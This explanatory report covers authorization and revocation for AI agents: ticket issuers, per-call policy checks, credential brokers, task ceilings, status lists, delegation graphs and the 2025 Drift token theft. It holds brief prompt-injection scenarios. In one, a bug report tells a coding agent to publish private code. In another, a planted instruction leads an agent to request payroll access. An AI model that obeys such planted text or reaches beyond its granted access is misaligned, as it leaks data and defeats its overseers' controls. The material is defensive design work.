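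Zanzibar only checks whether a user has a certain relation to an object, such as "viewer" of a document. If a language model took one second to judge whether the action suits the task for each of the agent's 600 calls, the checks would add ten minutes, a quarter of the agent's working time. This delay is why Google's newer design prepares so much of its information beforehand.

A policy service also has to be available. Pang and colleagues say that without an answer from Zanzibar, services would have to deny their users access. Zanzibar's availability stayed above 99.999% for three years, which they equate to less than two minutes of worldwide downtime a quarter. They count a request as successful if the answer comes within five seconds, or fifteen when it needs very recent data, so a slow answer can stall an agent without counting as a failure. A laboratory with a single policy server is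 unlikely to match Zanzibar's availability. At 99.9%, the server would be down for about 43 minutes a month, enough to interrupt all 1,000 agents for longer than a whole task.

### Remembered decisions

Large policy services save time by reusing recent answers, a practice Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. Suppose a researcher removes the agent from the results table's access list and then adds confidential results. If the service checks an old copy of the list, the agent can read the confidential results, even though they were added after it lost access. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem.

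Zanzibar uses a token that records a time to avoid checking new content against outdated permissions. When someone changes the content, the service that stores the content gets a token from Zanzibar and keeps the token with the new version. The service includes the token in later checks, and Zanzibar then uses permissions at least as recent as that version. To share saved answers among many callers, Zanzibar rounds the times at which it evaluates permissions, for instance to one or ten seconds.

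The token protects new content, but an agent that has just lost access might still be able to read older results for a short time unless the service requests newer permissions. Services that use Zanzibar usually allow this. Checks that could use data more than ten seconds old outnumbered those that needed fresher data by about 100 to one. A laboratory that reuses decisions also has to choose, for each kind of call, whether an old decision is acceptable. It might allow one for reading logs but require a fresh one for deleting a dataset.

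### False refusals

If a check wrongly refuses one legitimate call in 1,000, and the errors are independent, an agent that makes 600 calls during its task has a 45% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. It may find another way to do the work, or it may abandon the investigation.

Agent-Sentry, a system that compares an agent's actions with those of past runs, let through 95.1% of harmless runs in tests, according to Rashidi. At that rate, it would block about 49 in every 1,000. That may be acceptable for an agent that makes payments, but it would be a nuisance for one that only reads logs. Surapani and colleagues want developers to report false refusals, delay and the number of human approvals alongside the attacks their systems stop, since a system can stop every attack by refusing everything.

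Administrators can learn from refusals and unused permissions, but neither is conclusive. In Cloudflare's design, a review process looks for permissions that successful tasks never use and refusals that often accompany failed tasks. It then proposes a change to the template. A person must approve the change, which applies only to future tasks. Silverlock cautions that repeated refusals prove little on their own, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine. An unused permission may be there for a rare emergency.

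### Calls that avoid the check

A per-call check covers only the calls that reach the enforcement point. Google's preview feature does not check responses that the agent's model streams piece by piece, so a company that relies on it has to turn streaming off or use another control. A harness can't monitor what a remote MCP server does with its own access to other systems. A job that the laboratory's agent starts on the GPU cluster runs as a separate program, so its queries bypass the harness if it can reach the database directly.

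Silverlock therefore adds a second enforcement point in the network, which limits where the agent and any programs it starts can connect. The two enforcement points should fail independently, so that a bug in the harness doesn't also open the network. The network controls usually can't distinguish harmless queries from harmful ones, because encryption hides their contents. For the GPU job, the laboratory could block direct connections from the cluster to the database and make the job send its queries through a gateway that checks them.

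## What does a central issuer give that per-call checks do not?

A central issuer gives each new agent an identity that services can verify without earlier contact with that agent, even when the services belong to other organisations. It can also write a task ceiling into a ticket, so each service can enforce the ceiling without contacting another machine. Per-call checks alone provide neither. A policy service or a simpler tool can usually provide the other benefits that people claim for ticket issuers.

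### Keeping secrets away from the agent

Long-lived API keys leak easily. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that many agent frameworks add to the risk by guiding developers to store these keys in unencrypted environment variables, which the agent's program can read. With a ticket issuer, the agent needs only credentials that expire within minutes.

Checking permission at every call doesn't remove the API key. A tool server has to identify the caller before it can apply its rules. If it uses an API key for this, the agent's side has to present the key with each of the 600 calls, whether the server then checks its own rules or queries a policy service.

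A credential broker solves this without tickets. The agent sends its request to a separate program, which adds the key, forwards the request to the service and returns the response. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a broker that runs beside each agent in a healthcare system and also limits the size, rate and destination of requests. An audit of those agents had found keys in start-up scripts and in configuration files that any user of the machine could read. *aiAuthZ* (2026) pairs a broker with per-call authorization on a separate machine, which leaves no secrets on the agent's machine.

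Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a broker that their own company sells. Code in the agent's sandbox made an authenticated request to GitHub, even though the key was not in any of the environment variables, files or request headers they examined. The broker also didn't send the key to three websites that return whatever they receive. All 16 security probes gave the expected result. One connection failed because a configuration error made the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request, but the key did not leak.

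A broker protects the key, but a manipulated agent can still misuse the access it gives, for example by asking the broker to delete a table if the key permits it. Kenney and colleagues scored threats on a scale up to 25, using their own judgement. Adding the broker lowered the score for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but lowered the score for a connection with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) therefore propose a broker that offers the agent a few narrow actions instead of general use of the key. They have built a prototype and planned its evaluation.

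The issuer's remaining advantage is that it can make long-lived API keys unnecessary. A broker in front of four services with year-long keys has to store all four, which makes it a target for thieves. Kenney and colleagues cite the AI platform Hugging Face, which disclosed in 2024 that it had detected unauthorized access to secrets stored there. If the four services accept tickets, the laboratory can cancel the API keys. Most of that gain comes from using credentials that expire. Each service could issue its own, but the agent would then have to log in four times and present a secret each time. With a central issuer, it logs in once.

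### Recognising agents that a service has never seen

With local lists, the laboratory would have to add 36,000 new agents a day to the lists on all four tool servers. An authorization server like Neuman's replaces those additions with one lasting entry on each list.

A policy service also removes the lists by keeping the rules in one place. But before it can decide whether an agent may read a table, something must establish that the caller is that agent. The system in *aiAuthZ* attaches proof of the human sender's identity to each incoming message, which blocks impersonation attempts that a policy that checks only actions would miss.

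The ride-hailing company Uber uses a central issuer for this purpose. Mathew, Borole and Huang (2026), in *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents*, describe how an agent there gets its identity:

1. The program that hosts the agent obtains a SPIFFE credential, which proves which program it is but not which agent it is running.
2. It presents this credential to a central token service and names the agent and the destination of the next call.
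3. The token service looks up the agent in a registry and checks that this program may host it.
4. If so, the token service issues a token for that one destination, valid for a few minutes.

The third step stops a program from impersonating an agent that runs elsewhere. Neither local rules nor a policy service can replace this procedure, though either can use its result. The token doesn't need to carry any permissions, so an issuer that only proves identity, as the Kerberos KDC does, is enough.

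### Fixing a task ceiling before the agent reads anything

Text that an agent reads during a task can change what the agent requests, but it can't change a limit that was set beforehand and that the agent can't alter. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a hypothetical attack on a coding agent whose user has 48 private code repositories. The agent summarises public bug reports, one of which contains an instruction to collect the private code and publish it. The design includes both a budget that makes extra permissions run out and a fixed ceiling. The budget still lets the agent keep access to eight of the private repositories for between 11 and 18 minutes each, which is ample time to copy code, but the ceiling stops the code from getting out.

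Local rules can set a limit for a type of agent, such as "failure investigators may read the results table". They can't limit one agent to run 812 unless someone sends the task's details to all four servers before the task starts. A policy service can easily do this by storing the limit under the task's identifier when the agent starts and checking every call against it, as Cloudflare's Access Engine does. The protection therefore comes from setting the limit early and outside the agent, and a ticket is one way to deliver that limit to the services.

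In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) measured how far a task ceiling can reduce an agent's permissions. Employers usually give a person every permission their job might need, because nobody has time to work out a new set for each task. Noyan argues that doing so is feasible for agents, since their tasks arrive as text that a program can read. The study used 600 task descriptions from an imaginary company with six departments and 15 possible permissions. The most dangerous permissions counted three times as much as the least dangerous. Compared with granting everything, a ceiling for each department removed 27.9% of the weighted permissions. Adding a classifier, a small language model trained to select permissions from the task description, raised the figure to 84.4%.

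That figure counts permissions the classifier removed by mistake. In 21% of the 100 test tasks, it withheld at least one permission the task needed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose model from 2025, made this mistake in only 11% of tasks, but it granted something unnecessary in 42%, compared with 23% for the trained classifier. Noyan decided in advance that a usable system should withhold needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks, and that at least 90% of the permissions it grants should be needed, averaged over the types of permission. No tested setting met both conditions. Newer models may do better, but strictness isn't the only problem. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) reports a study in which leading models both left out needed permissions and granted sensitive or unused ones.

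*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) shows that a task can have several sets of permissions that are each sufficient, but only if nothing is removed. The laboratory's agent might find the cause of a failure by reading confidential results, or by rerunning the experiment on the GPU cluster without seeing those results. Neither set of permissions contains the other, so "least privilege" doesn't determine which to grant. Simple risk ratings don't settle the choice either. Microsoft's own scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses where a program accepts requests) and one that reaches 11. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

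The ceiling also has to be based on text that attackers cannot alter. Noyan warns that an attacker who can change the task description can make the classifier grant too much. Suppose the laboratory's system creates each task and pastes the failed run's last error message into the description. Anyone who can write that error message can then influence the ceiling before the agent has read anything. A fixed template in which only the run number changes avoids this.

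An agent's plan is incomplete when it starts, so even a careful ceiling must include access the agent might turn out to need. If the agent may need to compare run 812 with any of the previous 50 runs, the ceiling has to include all 50. A ceiling can reliably exclude payroll and outside email, but it is little help in deciding which of the 50 runs the agent should be reading at 14:20.

### Working without contact with the centre

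Tickets let an agent keep working through a short outage of the issuer. This is an advantage only over per-call checks that rely on a policy service, since local checks do better still by having no central service that can fail. Tool servers could also save the policy service's answers and use them during an outage, with the same risk of relying on outdated facts as with tickets.

Offline verification is harder to replace when the services belong to different organisations. Suppose the laboratory's agent needs data from a partner university. The university can check every call against its own rules, but it must first verify who is calling. It could query the laboratory's policy service on every call, but then its database would depend on another organisation's machine, and the laboratory would see each request the database received.

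Kalyanasundaram, in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, argues that organisations may reject both that dependence and that visibility. The paper points out that ordinary federation, in which organisations agree to accept each other's logins, also needs an arrangement for every pair, which suits long partnerships better than brief contacts between many agents. It proposes signed credentials that the agent carries:

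1. The laboratory signs a statement of who the agent is, who is responsible for it and what it may do.
2. The agent presents the statement to the university and can leave out details that the university doesn't need.
3. The university looks up the laboratory's public key and checks a shared list of acceptable issuers.
4. It verifies the signature itself, without contacting the laboratory.

This design needs issuers, but different parties can use different ones. The shared list is the central part, and somebody has to decide who belongs on it. Because the laboratory isn't involved in each check, it has no simple way to cancel the statement quickly if someone takes over the agent.

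A valid signature also doesn't ensure that the two organisations agree on what a permission means. The university may not know whether the laboratory's `results:read` covers raw patient data or only summary tables. Surapani and colleagues checked an illustrative workflow between two organisations against seven requirements, including a traceable chain of responsibility, permissions that only narrow, and linked audit records, and the workflow met none of them. They found no documented system of this kind in the literature they reviewed, so the benefit is still mostly hypothetical. At present, an organisation can rely on another's issuer more safely for an agent's identity than for the agent's permissions.

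### Refusing and recording requests in one place

The issuer receives every ticket request and can both refuse and record it. By contrast, four tool servers with local rules produce four separate logs, none of which shows what the agent did at the other three. This gives the issuer a clear advantage over local checks, but a policy service has a larger one because it receives every call, not just ticket requests.

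An issuer could use its central position to refuse dangerous combinations, such as permission to read customer data together with permission to email outsiders. Noyan tested such rules, derived from the imaginary company's written policy, and found that they added no measurable protection when the classifier was working. With the classifier bypassed, the rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments, but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. The issuer can check only whether an agent would be able to read the data and send an email, and many legitimate tasks require both. Noyan concludes that the system should apply such rules at call time, with finer permissions, when it can check whether the agent is about to send the data it has read.

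The issuer's log also doesn't show what an agent does with a ticket. With ten-minute tickets, one run of the example agent makes 600 calls but leaves only 17 log entries, one for the login and 16 for tickets. The log shows that the agent could use the results database between 14:20 and 14:30, but not whether it read one row, copied the whole table or never connected. If a researcher discovers that someone has deleted a dataset, the log can show which agents held a ticket allowing deletion, but not which one deleted the dataset. With 1,000 agents at work, the list of possible agents may be long.

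The list is still useful after a break-in. If an agent never received a ticket for payroll, and payroll accepts only tickets, investigators can leave payroll out of their search. If an agent that investigates failed experiments requests a payroll ticket, that request is also a warning.

To find out what happened, investigators need records from the places where the calls took effect. Silverlock observes that an agent which read ten thousand records poses a very different risk from one that changed ten thousand. Cloudflare's proposed activity log therefore separates reading, creating, updating and deleting, and records the outcome of each action and, where the service reports it, the amount of data returned. A policy service's own log isn't enough either, because a call it allowed may have failed afterwards. In its draft guide *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), the Coalition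 for Secure AI, an industry group, asks organisations to log both the issue of tokens and the calls made with them, using a shared identifier to link all the events in one workflow.

The issuer does improve the services' logs by supplying names to record. Mathew and colleagues describe a case in which an on-call engineer asked an agent to investigate an alert. That agent passed the work to a second agent, which passed it to a third, which proposed a change to the company's code. The proposal carried the third agent's name, and nobody could trace it back to the engineer. Uber's token service now puts the engineer and every agent in the chain into each token, so any system that receives the call can record them all. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all of their systems.

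### How much load tickets save

The example laboratory runs N = 1,000 agents at once, and each works for D = 2,400 seconds (40 minutes) and uses S = 4 services. If a ticket lasts T seconds, an agent needs D/T tickets for each service, plus one login. Agents start at a rate of N/D per second, so the issuer receives

(N/D) × (1 + S × D/T) requests a second.

With ten-minute tickets (T = 600), each run makes 17 requests. The total is 1,000/2,400 × 17, or about 7 requests a second, compared with 250 queries a second for a policy service.

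| Ticket lifetime | Tickets in one run | Requests to the issuer each second |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 4 | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 16 | 7 |
| 1 minute | 160 | 67 |
| 16 seconds | 600 | 250 |
| One call | 600 | 250 |

Ten-minute tickets therefore cut the central load by a factor of 35, and one-minute tickets by a factor of less than four. The saving disappears when tickets last only 16 seconds, the average time between one agent's calls to the same service. If they expire sooner than that, almost every call needs its own ticket.

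These figures assume that agents start at a steady rate, spread their calls evenly over the services and renew each ticket until the task ends. They leave out sub-agents, retries and the work each request takes, which may be greater for a policy that examines a call's arguments. The assumption of a steady start matters most. If the GPU cluster comes back from maintenance and all 1,000 agents start within ten seconds, the issuer receives 5,000 requests, or 500 a second, which is twice the policy service's normal load. Ten minutes later all the tickets expire together and another 4,000 requests arrive, unless the issuer varies their lifetimes a little.

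The comparison also assumes that the policy service makes a new decision for every call. If tool servers cached its answers for ten minutes, each agent would cause 16 queries instead of 600, and the policy service would receive about 7 queries a second, the same as the issuer. So the saving comes from using one decision for many calls, which caching can do as well as tickets.

*SAGA* (2025), a research design for controlling which agents may contact each other, limits each token by number of requests as well as by time. Once an agent uses up its quota, it has to go back to the central provider. The paper finds that larger quotas sharply reduce the average overhead per request, but they also let a compromised agent act for longer without interruption. A quota of 50 calls would suit the example agent quite well. It makes 150 calls to each service, so it would need 12 tokens and a login, and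 the issuer would receive about 5 requests a second.

Very short-lived tickets are practical if the issuer is fast. Mathew and colleagues report that 99% of Uber's token exchanges take less than 40 milliseconds. At 40 milliseconds each, 600 exchanges would take 24 seconds, or 1% of the agent's working time. But a single-call ticket is a per-call check by the issuer. The issuer can consider the details of the call, as a policy service does, but the agent can no longer work when the issuer is unreachable.

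### Which benefits need a central issuer

| Claimed benefit | Local per-call checks | Central policy service | Where the benefit comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent holds no long-lived secrets | With a broker | With a broker | Expiring credentials, or the broker |
| Services keep no record of each agent | No | It holds the rules but still needs verified identities | A shared issuer of identities |
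| The task ceiling precedes untrusted text | Only for a type of agent | Yes | Deciding in advance |
| Work continues through a short outage | Yes, as there is no centre | Only with saved answers | Deciding in advance |
| Other organisations can verify the agent | No | Only by querying it | Signed credentials |
| One place can refuse and record requests | No | Yes, for every call | Centralisation |
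| The centre receives fewer requests | Yes, as there is no centre | Only with saved answers | Deciding in advance |

A policy service can supply the benefits of centralisation and of deciding in advance, and any short-lived credential supplies those of expiry.

The main reasons to add an issuer are the identities in the second row and the signed credentials in the fifth. A laboratory with one policy service and an identity service such as SPIFFE already has most of this internally and may gain little from adding an issuer of permissions. An issuer is more useful if some of the laboratory's services can't query the policy service or must keep running when it is down. A ticket that contains the task ceiling gives those services a limit they can enforce on their own.

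### Combining a ticket with per-call checks

Tickets and per-call checks complement each other because they fail in different ways. A ticket's limits are safe from later manipulation, but they have to be broad. Per-call checks can be narrower, although they depend on facts that an attacker may have influenced. In the combined design, the ticket sets the most an agent may do in the task, and per-call checks decide what it may do at each moment within that limit.

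Uber runs a similar system. Its token service issues a short-lived token for one destination, and a gateway then decides whether the agent may use each tool and removes sensitive data from the results when necessary. Mathew and colleagues report that thousands of agents inside the company use it. They report the token service's speed but not how many harmful calls the gateway has stopped. The tokens contain the identities of the people and agents involved, but not yet the task.

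An example from the Coalition for Secure AI divides the rules between the token and the per-call check. An agent that processes invoices has a token that lets it view invoices and propose payments for certain cost centres. Each time the agent tries to pay, the payment service also checks that the amount is no more than 5,000, that the supplier is on an approved list and that a risk score is below 70. The list and the score can change during the day, so they would soon be out of date in a token.

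A per-call check may only restrict what the ticket allows. If it could add permissions, an attacker who manipulated it could raise the ticket's limits, and setting them early would achieve nothing. Silverlock applies the same rule to people. A person can approve a risky action within those limits, such as deleting one named file, but any action outside them requires someone to authorize a new task. This will annoy a researcher who wants the agent to finish, but it also prevents an attacker from getting past the limits by having the agent send a convincing request for approval.

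Combining tickets with per-call checks requires common names for resources. If the ticket refers to "the results table" and the policy service uses the table's internal database name, the two sets of rules may cover different things without anyone noticing. The combination also works best when each task is done for one person. Silverlock describes an agent that serves a whole team, where Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not. If the agent has read the figures for Alice, it might reveal them when Bob asks a question. Limiting the agent's access to what both may see prevents this but makes the agent less useful to Alice. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that fully solves this problem.

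For run 812, the laboratory could use the ceiling suggested earlier, which lets the agent search that run's logs, read the results table, start up to three approved jobs and post in one channel. The log store can check searches against the ticket by itself. The other services also query the policy service, which records which sensitive data the agent has read. If 540 of the 600 calls are log searches, the policy service receives 25 queries a second from all the agents instead of 250, and the issuer receives about 7 requests.

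| Time | What the agent tries to do | What decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Start the task | Issuer | It fixes the ceiling and issues the first tickets |
| 14:05 | Search the logs for run 812 | Log store, from the ticket | Allowed |
| 14:20 | Read the unpublished results of run 812 | Database, then policy service | Allowed, and the policy service records the read |
| 14:24 | Get a ticket for payroll, after reading a planted instruction | Issuer | Refused, because payroll is outside the ceiling |
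| 14:27 | Post the results in the team's channel | Messaging service, then policy service | Refused, because a visitor has joined the channel |
| 14:32 | Start a fourth job | GPU cluster, from the ticket and its own count | Refused, because the limit is three |

The issuer can refuse the payroll ticket without recognising the planted instruction as an attack, because investigating a failed run never requires payroll access. The refusal at 14:27 requires the policy service. It was reasonable for the issuer to permit posting to the channel when it fixed the ceiling at 14:00, because only team members could read the channel and the agent had not yet seen any results. The visitor joined at 14:10, so a ticket alone would have let the agent show the unpublished results to someone outside the team. The policy service can refuse that post and still allow a message without the figures, telling the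 team that the agent has found the cause of the failure.

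## How quickly can an agent's access be withdrawn?

If services verify ten-minute tickets themselves, an agent can keep working for up to 15 minutes after the laboratory withdraws its access. If a policy service makes a fresh decision for every call, the agent loses access at its next call.

Suppose the agent investigating run 812 gets a ten-minute ticket for the results database at 14:10. At 14:11 a researcher notices that the agent is copying results from unrelated experiments, and an administrator withdraws its access at the KDC. This changes a record at the KDC but doesn't change the ticket, and the database checks the ticket without contacting the KDC. The agent can therefore keep using the database until the ticket expires at 14:20.

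The administrator could block the agent at the database, but would have to do the same at the other three services. The administrator could also replace the key that the database shares with the KDC and discard the old one. That makes every existing ticket for the database unreadable, so it also interrupts the other 999 agents until they get new tickets.

### Renewal and the list of stolen tickets

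Kerberos mainly relies on short ticket lifetimes to withdraw access. An agent could get short-lived tickets by logging in every few minutes, but it would then need constant access to its long-term key. Neuman and colleagues consider that a greater risk than a long-lived ticket, so they offer renewable tickets instead.

A renewable ticket has two expiry times. Suppose the agent's ticket-granting ticket expires at 14:10 and is renewable until 15:00. If the agent sends it to the KDC before 14:10, the KDC returns a ticket with a new session key and a later expiry time, which can be no later than 15:00. If the agent misses the 14:10 deadline, it has to log in again.

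At each renewal, the KDC can check a "hot-list" of cancelled tickets and refuse to renew any reported stolen. It can also refuse to issue service tickets to anyone who presents a cancelled ticket-granting ticket. The specification makes the renewal check optional, so the laboratory should confirm that its KDC performs it.

The list can identify suspect tickets by a range of login times. Renewing a ticket doesn't change its login time, so the range also covers copies that a thief has already renewed. But it can include innocent agents' tickets too. If the laboratory knows only that the stolen ticket came from an agent that logged in between 14:00 and 14:10, and the list doesn't record names, the laboratory has to cancel the tickets of all 250 agents that logged in then.

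The list also protects work that starts later. If the agent queues a GPU job for 02:00, a working ticket would sit in the queue for hours, where someone might steal it. The KDC can issue a postdated ticket instead, which services must reject until the KDC validates it after its start time. If someone reports the ticket stolen before then, the KDC refuses to validate it.

The list has no effect on service tickets that the agent or a thief already holds. It also has no effect at another organisation's KDC unless that KDC receives it. For example, if the agent holds a one-hour ticket-granting ticket for a partner university's KDC and the laboratory hasn't sent its list there, the agent can keep getting university service tickets for the rest of the hour, even if each lasts only ten minutes.

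### Calculating the revocation window

Let L be the lifetime of a service ticket and s the clock tolerance, which also delays expiry. In the worst case, the issuer grants a ticket just before the administrator withdraws access, and the window is

L + s.

If the withdrawal comes at a random moment in the ticket's life, the ticket has L/2 left on average, so the mean window is L/2 + s.

The example agent makes 15 calls a minute. With ten-minute tickets and five minutes' tolerance, it can keep making calls for up to 15 minutes after its access is withdrawn, which allows 225 calls. The average is 10 minutes and 150 calls. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) suggests a similar budget for agents that have lost their authority. The budget is the rate of operations multiplied by the sum of the token's lifetime and the time it takes to deliver the withdrawal.

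| Ticket lifetime | Worst case with 5 minutes' tolerance | Worst case with 1 minute's tolerance | Requests to the issuer each second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 45 minutes, 675 calls | 41 minutes, 615 calls | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 15 minutes, 225 calls | 11 minutes, 165 calls | 7 |
| 1 minute | 6 minutes, 90 calls | 2 minutes, 30 calls | 67 |

The number of tickets the issuer must grant is inversely proportional to their lifetime, L. Shortening that lifetime from ten minutes to one therefore multiplies the issuer's load by almost ten, but with a five-minute clock tolerance it only cuts the worst-case withdrawal time from 15 minutes to six. Reducing the tolerance to one minute cuts another four minutes without adding to the load, though the laboratory must then keep its clocks more closely synchronized.

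These counts assume that the caller keeps to the agent's usual pace. A thief making 100 calls a second could make 90,000 in 15 minutes. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends limiting the number of operations a credential allows, which bounds the damage even if the withdrawal is late. With the quota of 50 calls per ticket suggested earlier, the thief would have to stop after 50 at each service. The service must count the calls and separately limit how much data one call can return, since a single call may export a whole table.

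Members of an OpenID Foundation working group have seen production systems store tokens with four-month lifetimes for agents to use, according to the Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026). If services verify such a token for themselves, whoever holds it may be able to use it for months after the organisation withdraws access. The Foundation recommends that most agents' tokens expire within minutes.

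### Checking with a central service

When a policy service decides on each call and nobody saves its answers, the window lasts until the agent's next call, about four seconds on average. If tool servers save the answers, the window lasts as long as they keep them, so keeping them for ten minutes gives a window of ten minutes, or 150 calls. That is shorter than the window for a ten-minute ticket because each server measures the age of an answer on its own clock and needs no allowance for differences between clocks. Zanzibar, too, can use slightly old permissions for most checks, so it may not apply a withdrawal at once.

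Token introspection, defined in the OAuth standard RFC 7662, lets a laboratory cancel a token almost as quickly. Tool servers already need this query for opaque tokens, and the response includes whether the token is still active. If they send it for every call, the authorization server receives as many queries as a policy service would. But the authorization server checks only the token, so a token for the results table is active whether the agent asks for run 812 or run 813. A laboratory willing to make a central query for every call would therefore get more from a policy service.

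### Published lists of cancelled tokens

With a status list, the issuer gives each token a position in a list and publishes a signed file that shows which positions it has cancelled. Each service downloads the file at regular intervals and looks up tokens in its own copy. A cancelled token can keep working for up to the time between downloads, plus the age of the file when the service downloads it.

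The laboratory has about 4,000 unexpired tokens at any time, so a list with one bit per token takes up only 500 bytes, apart from the signature. If each of the four services downloads the list once a minute, they make four requests a minute in total, and an agent can keep its access for about one minute after it is withdrawn. One-minute tickets would need about 4,000 requests a minute and, with five minutes' tolerance, would still let the agent keep its access for up to six minutes.

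Because the issuer signs the list, any web server can distribute it, and services can still get a recent copy during a short outage of the issuer. The laboratory has to decide what a service should do when it can't download a new list. Refusing all tokens stops the agents, while relying on the old list lets newly revoked tokens work for longer. A status list also can't reduce a token's access from writing to reading, so the agent has to get a new token for that.

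### Sending the withdrawal to each service

The issuer can also notify services when it withdraws access. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard for exchanging such security messages, including between organisations. One set of messages, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), covers changes such as the end of a login session. Kasselman and colleagues say that a service receiving a relevant message should reduce access, for example by ending the agent's session, discarding saved tokens or checking its policy again. After being notified of a withdrawal, the service must not keep using saved decisions that are no longer valid.

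South describes these messages as delivered in near-real time. Kasselman and colleagues require services to act "without undue delay" but don't set a limit in seconds. The laboratory should therefore measure the delay by cancelling a test agent's access and recording when each service first refuses the agent.

A service can detect that it failed to download a status list, but it can't easily tell that it missed a withdrawal message. Regular test messages can reveal a broken connection, but the service will keep accepting a withdrawn token until someone repairs the connection or the token expires. The laboratory therefore still needs short token lifetimes as a fallback.

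| Method | Worst-case window in the example | Central traffic in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute tickets alone | 15 minutes | 7 requests a second |
| Ten-minute tickets and a status list | About 1 minute | 7 requests a second and 4 downloads a minute |
| Ten-minute tickets and pushed messages | Delivery time, or 15 minutes if a message is lost | 7 requests a second and 4 messages per withdrawal |
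| Ten-minute tickets with introspection at every call | Until the next call | 257 requests a second |
| Policy service without saved answers | Until the next call | 250 queries a second |

Ten-minute tickets with a status list seem a good compromise for most of the example agent's work. The laboratory could require a fresh decision only for calls that can do serious damage in a minute, such as deleting a dataset or exporting a table.

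Withdrawing an agent's access, even immediately, stops only new calls. Zhou and Zhang point out that a saved result can remain after the agent loses access to its source, and that a sub-agent can continue after its parent has changed plan. So the administrator also has to stop the agent's own program and deal separately with any GPU jobs it has started.

An agent that has finished its task may still hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a client exchanges for new access tokens. South recommends deleting the agent's identity and removing it from every access list, because a leftover registration could give an attacker a way back in. The OpenID Foundation wants organisations to be able to cut off one agent without affecting the person it works for or any other agent, which is impossible if the agent uses the person's own password.

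### Withdrawing access from a chain of agents

If an agent has delegated work to sub-agents, the laboratory has to withdraw their access as well. When one authorization server issues every token in the chain through token exchange, it can refuse new tokens to the agent and all its sub-agents. But a chain may involve several authorization servers, and some may not have received notice of the withdrawal.

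Suppose the laboratory cuts off an agent at 14:01, but the agent's credential doesn't expire until 14:10. At 14:09 an outside company's server, unaware of the cutoff, accepts the credential and gives a sub-agent a new ten-minute token. The sub-agent can then work until 14:19, and another handover could extend access further. The outside server can prevent these extensions by never issuing a token that expires later than the credential used to obtain it, as Kerberos does with service tickets.

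South calls withdrawal largely unsolved for tokens that agents can narrow and pass on without contacting an issuer. With macaroons, for example, the issuer may not know which sub-agents hold copies. Every copy contains the original's identifier, so a service can reject them all by rejecting that identifier. But the laboratory still has to send the identifier to each service, and rejecting it cuts off every sub-agent that depends on the original.

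That may be too many, because a sub-agent can have permission from more than one source. Suppose the investigating agent and a nightly reporting agent both use the same summarising agent, which uses a chart-drawing agent. If the laboratory ends the investigation, the summarising agent should keep working for the nightly report.

Liu and colleagues designed VERA for this situation. It treats the delegations as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent it authorises. An agent has access if at least one unbroken path of arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point. If G is the graph and R is the set of delegations to withdraw, the agents that should lose access are

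reach(G) \ reach(G \ R),

meaning those that a path reached before the withdrawal and no path reaches afterwards.

| Delegation withdrawn | Agents that lose access |
|---|---|
| Investigating agent to summarising agent | None |
| Reporting agent to summarising agent | None |
| Both | Summarising agent and chart-drawing agent |

A simpler system might cut off the summarising agent and everything below it, which would stop the nightly report unnecessarily. If it removed only agents in its own organisation, it could miss a chart-drawing agent that a partner runs. In the last row of the table, a system that works out the effect of each withdrawal separately and then combines the results removes no agents, even though nobody authorises the summarising agent any longer. This shortcut left at least one agent with access it should have lost in about 21% of the roughly 40,000 sets of withdrawals tested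 on random graphs.

Liu and colleagues also tested VERA on 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for multi-agent programs. In 320 withdrawals, the shared agent still had permission from another source. VERA preserved the agent's access every time, while cutting off everything below the withdrawn delegation never did. This result is nearly true by definition, because they selected cases where another source of permission remained. The evidence on how often agents are shared is more useful but weaker. In 28 applications by other developers, 31 of the 47 graphs extracted from the code contained a component with more than one parent, but these graphs show how the programs pass control, which may differ from how they grant permission.

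The calculation adds little delay. For a graph of 2,000 agents, it took about 2 milliseconds, and verifying the signed evidence took just under half a second. A service does this work when it receives a withdrawal, not at every call. VERA doesn't deliver the withdrawal, so the laboratory still needs a status list or pushed messages.

VERA's rule suits a withdrawal that ends one working relationship. But if the summarising agent has itself been following an attacker's instructions, the laboratory should cancel all its access, including what the reporting agent granted. Each permission also needs its own calculation. If the summarising agent got permission to write only from the investigating agent, it should lose that permission but keep its permission to read.

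### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from customers of Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for business websites. The tokens connected Drift to each customer's Salesforce account, which holds sales and support records. The attackers didn't need to manipulate the chat agent because they had its credentials.

According to an investigation summarised in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers entered Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report for Google that the attackers used the stolen tokens against Salesforce customers from 8 August until at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected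 organisations.

Cloudflare (2025) was one of the victims and published a detailed timeline, which these dates combine with those from Google and Salesloft:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 August | Attackers begin using the stolen tokens |
| 12 August | They log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
| 17 August | They copy the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes |
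| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's access and refresh tokens |
| 23 August | The two companies notify Cloudflare |
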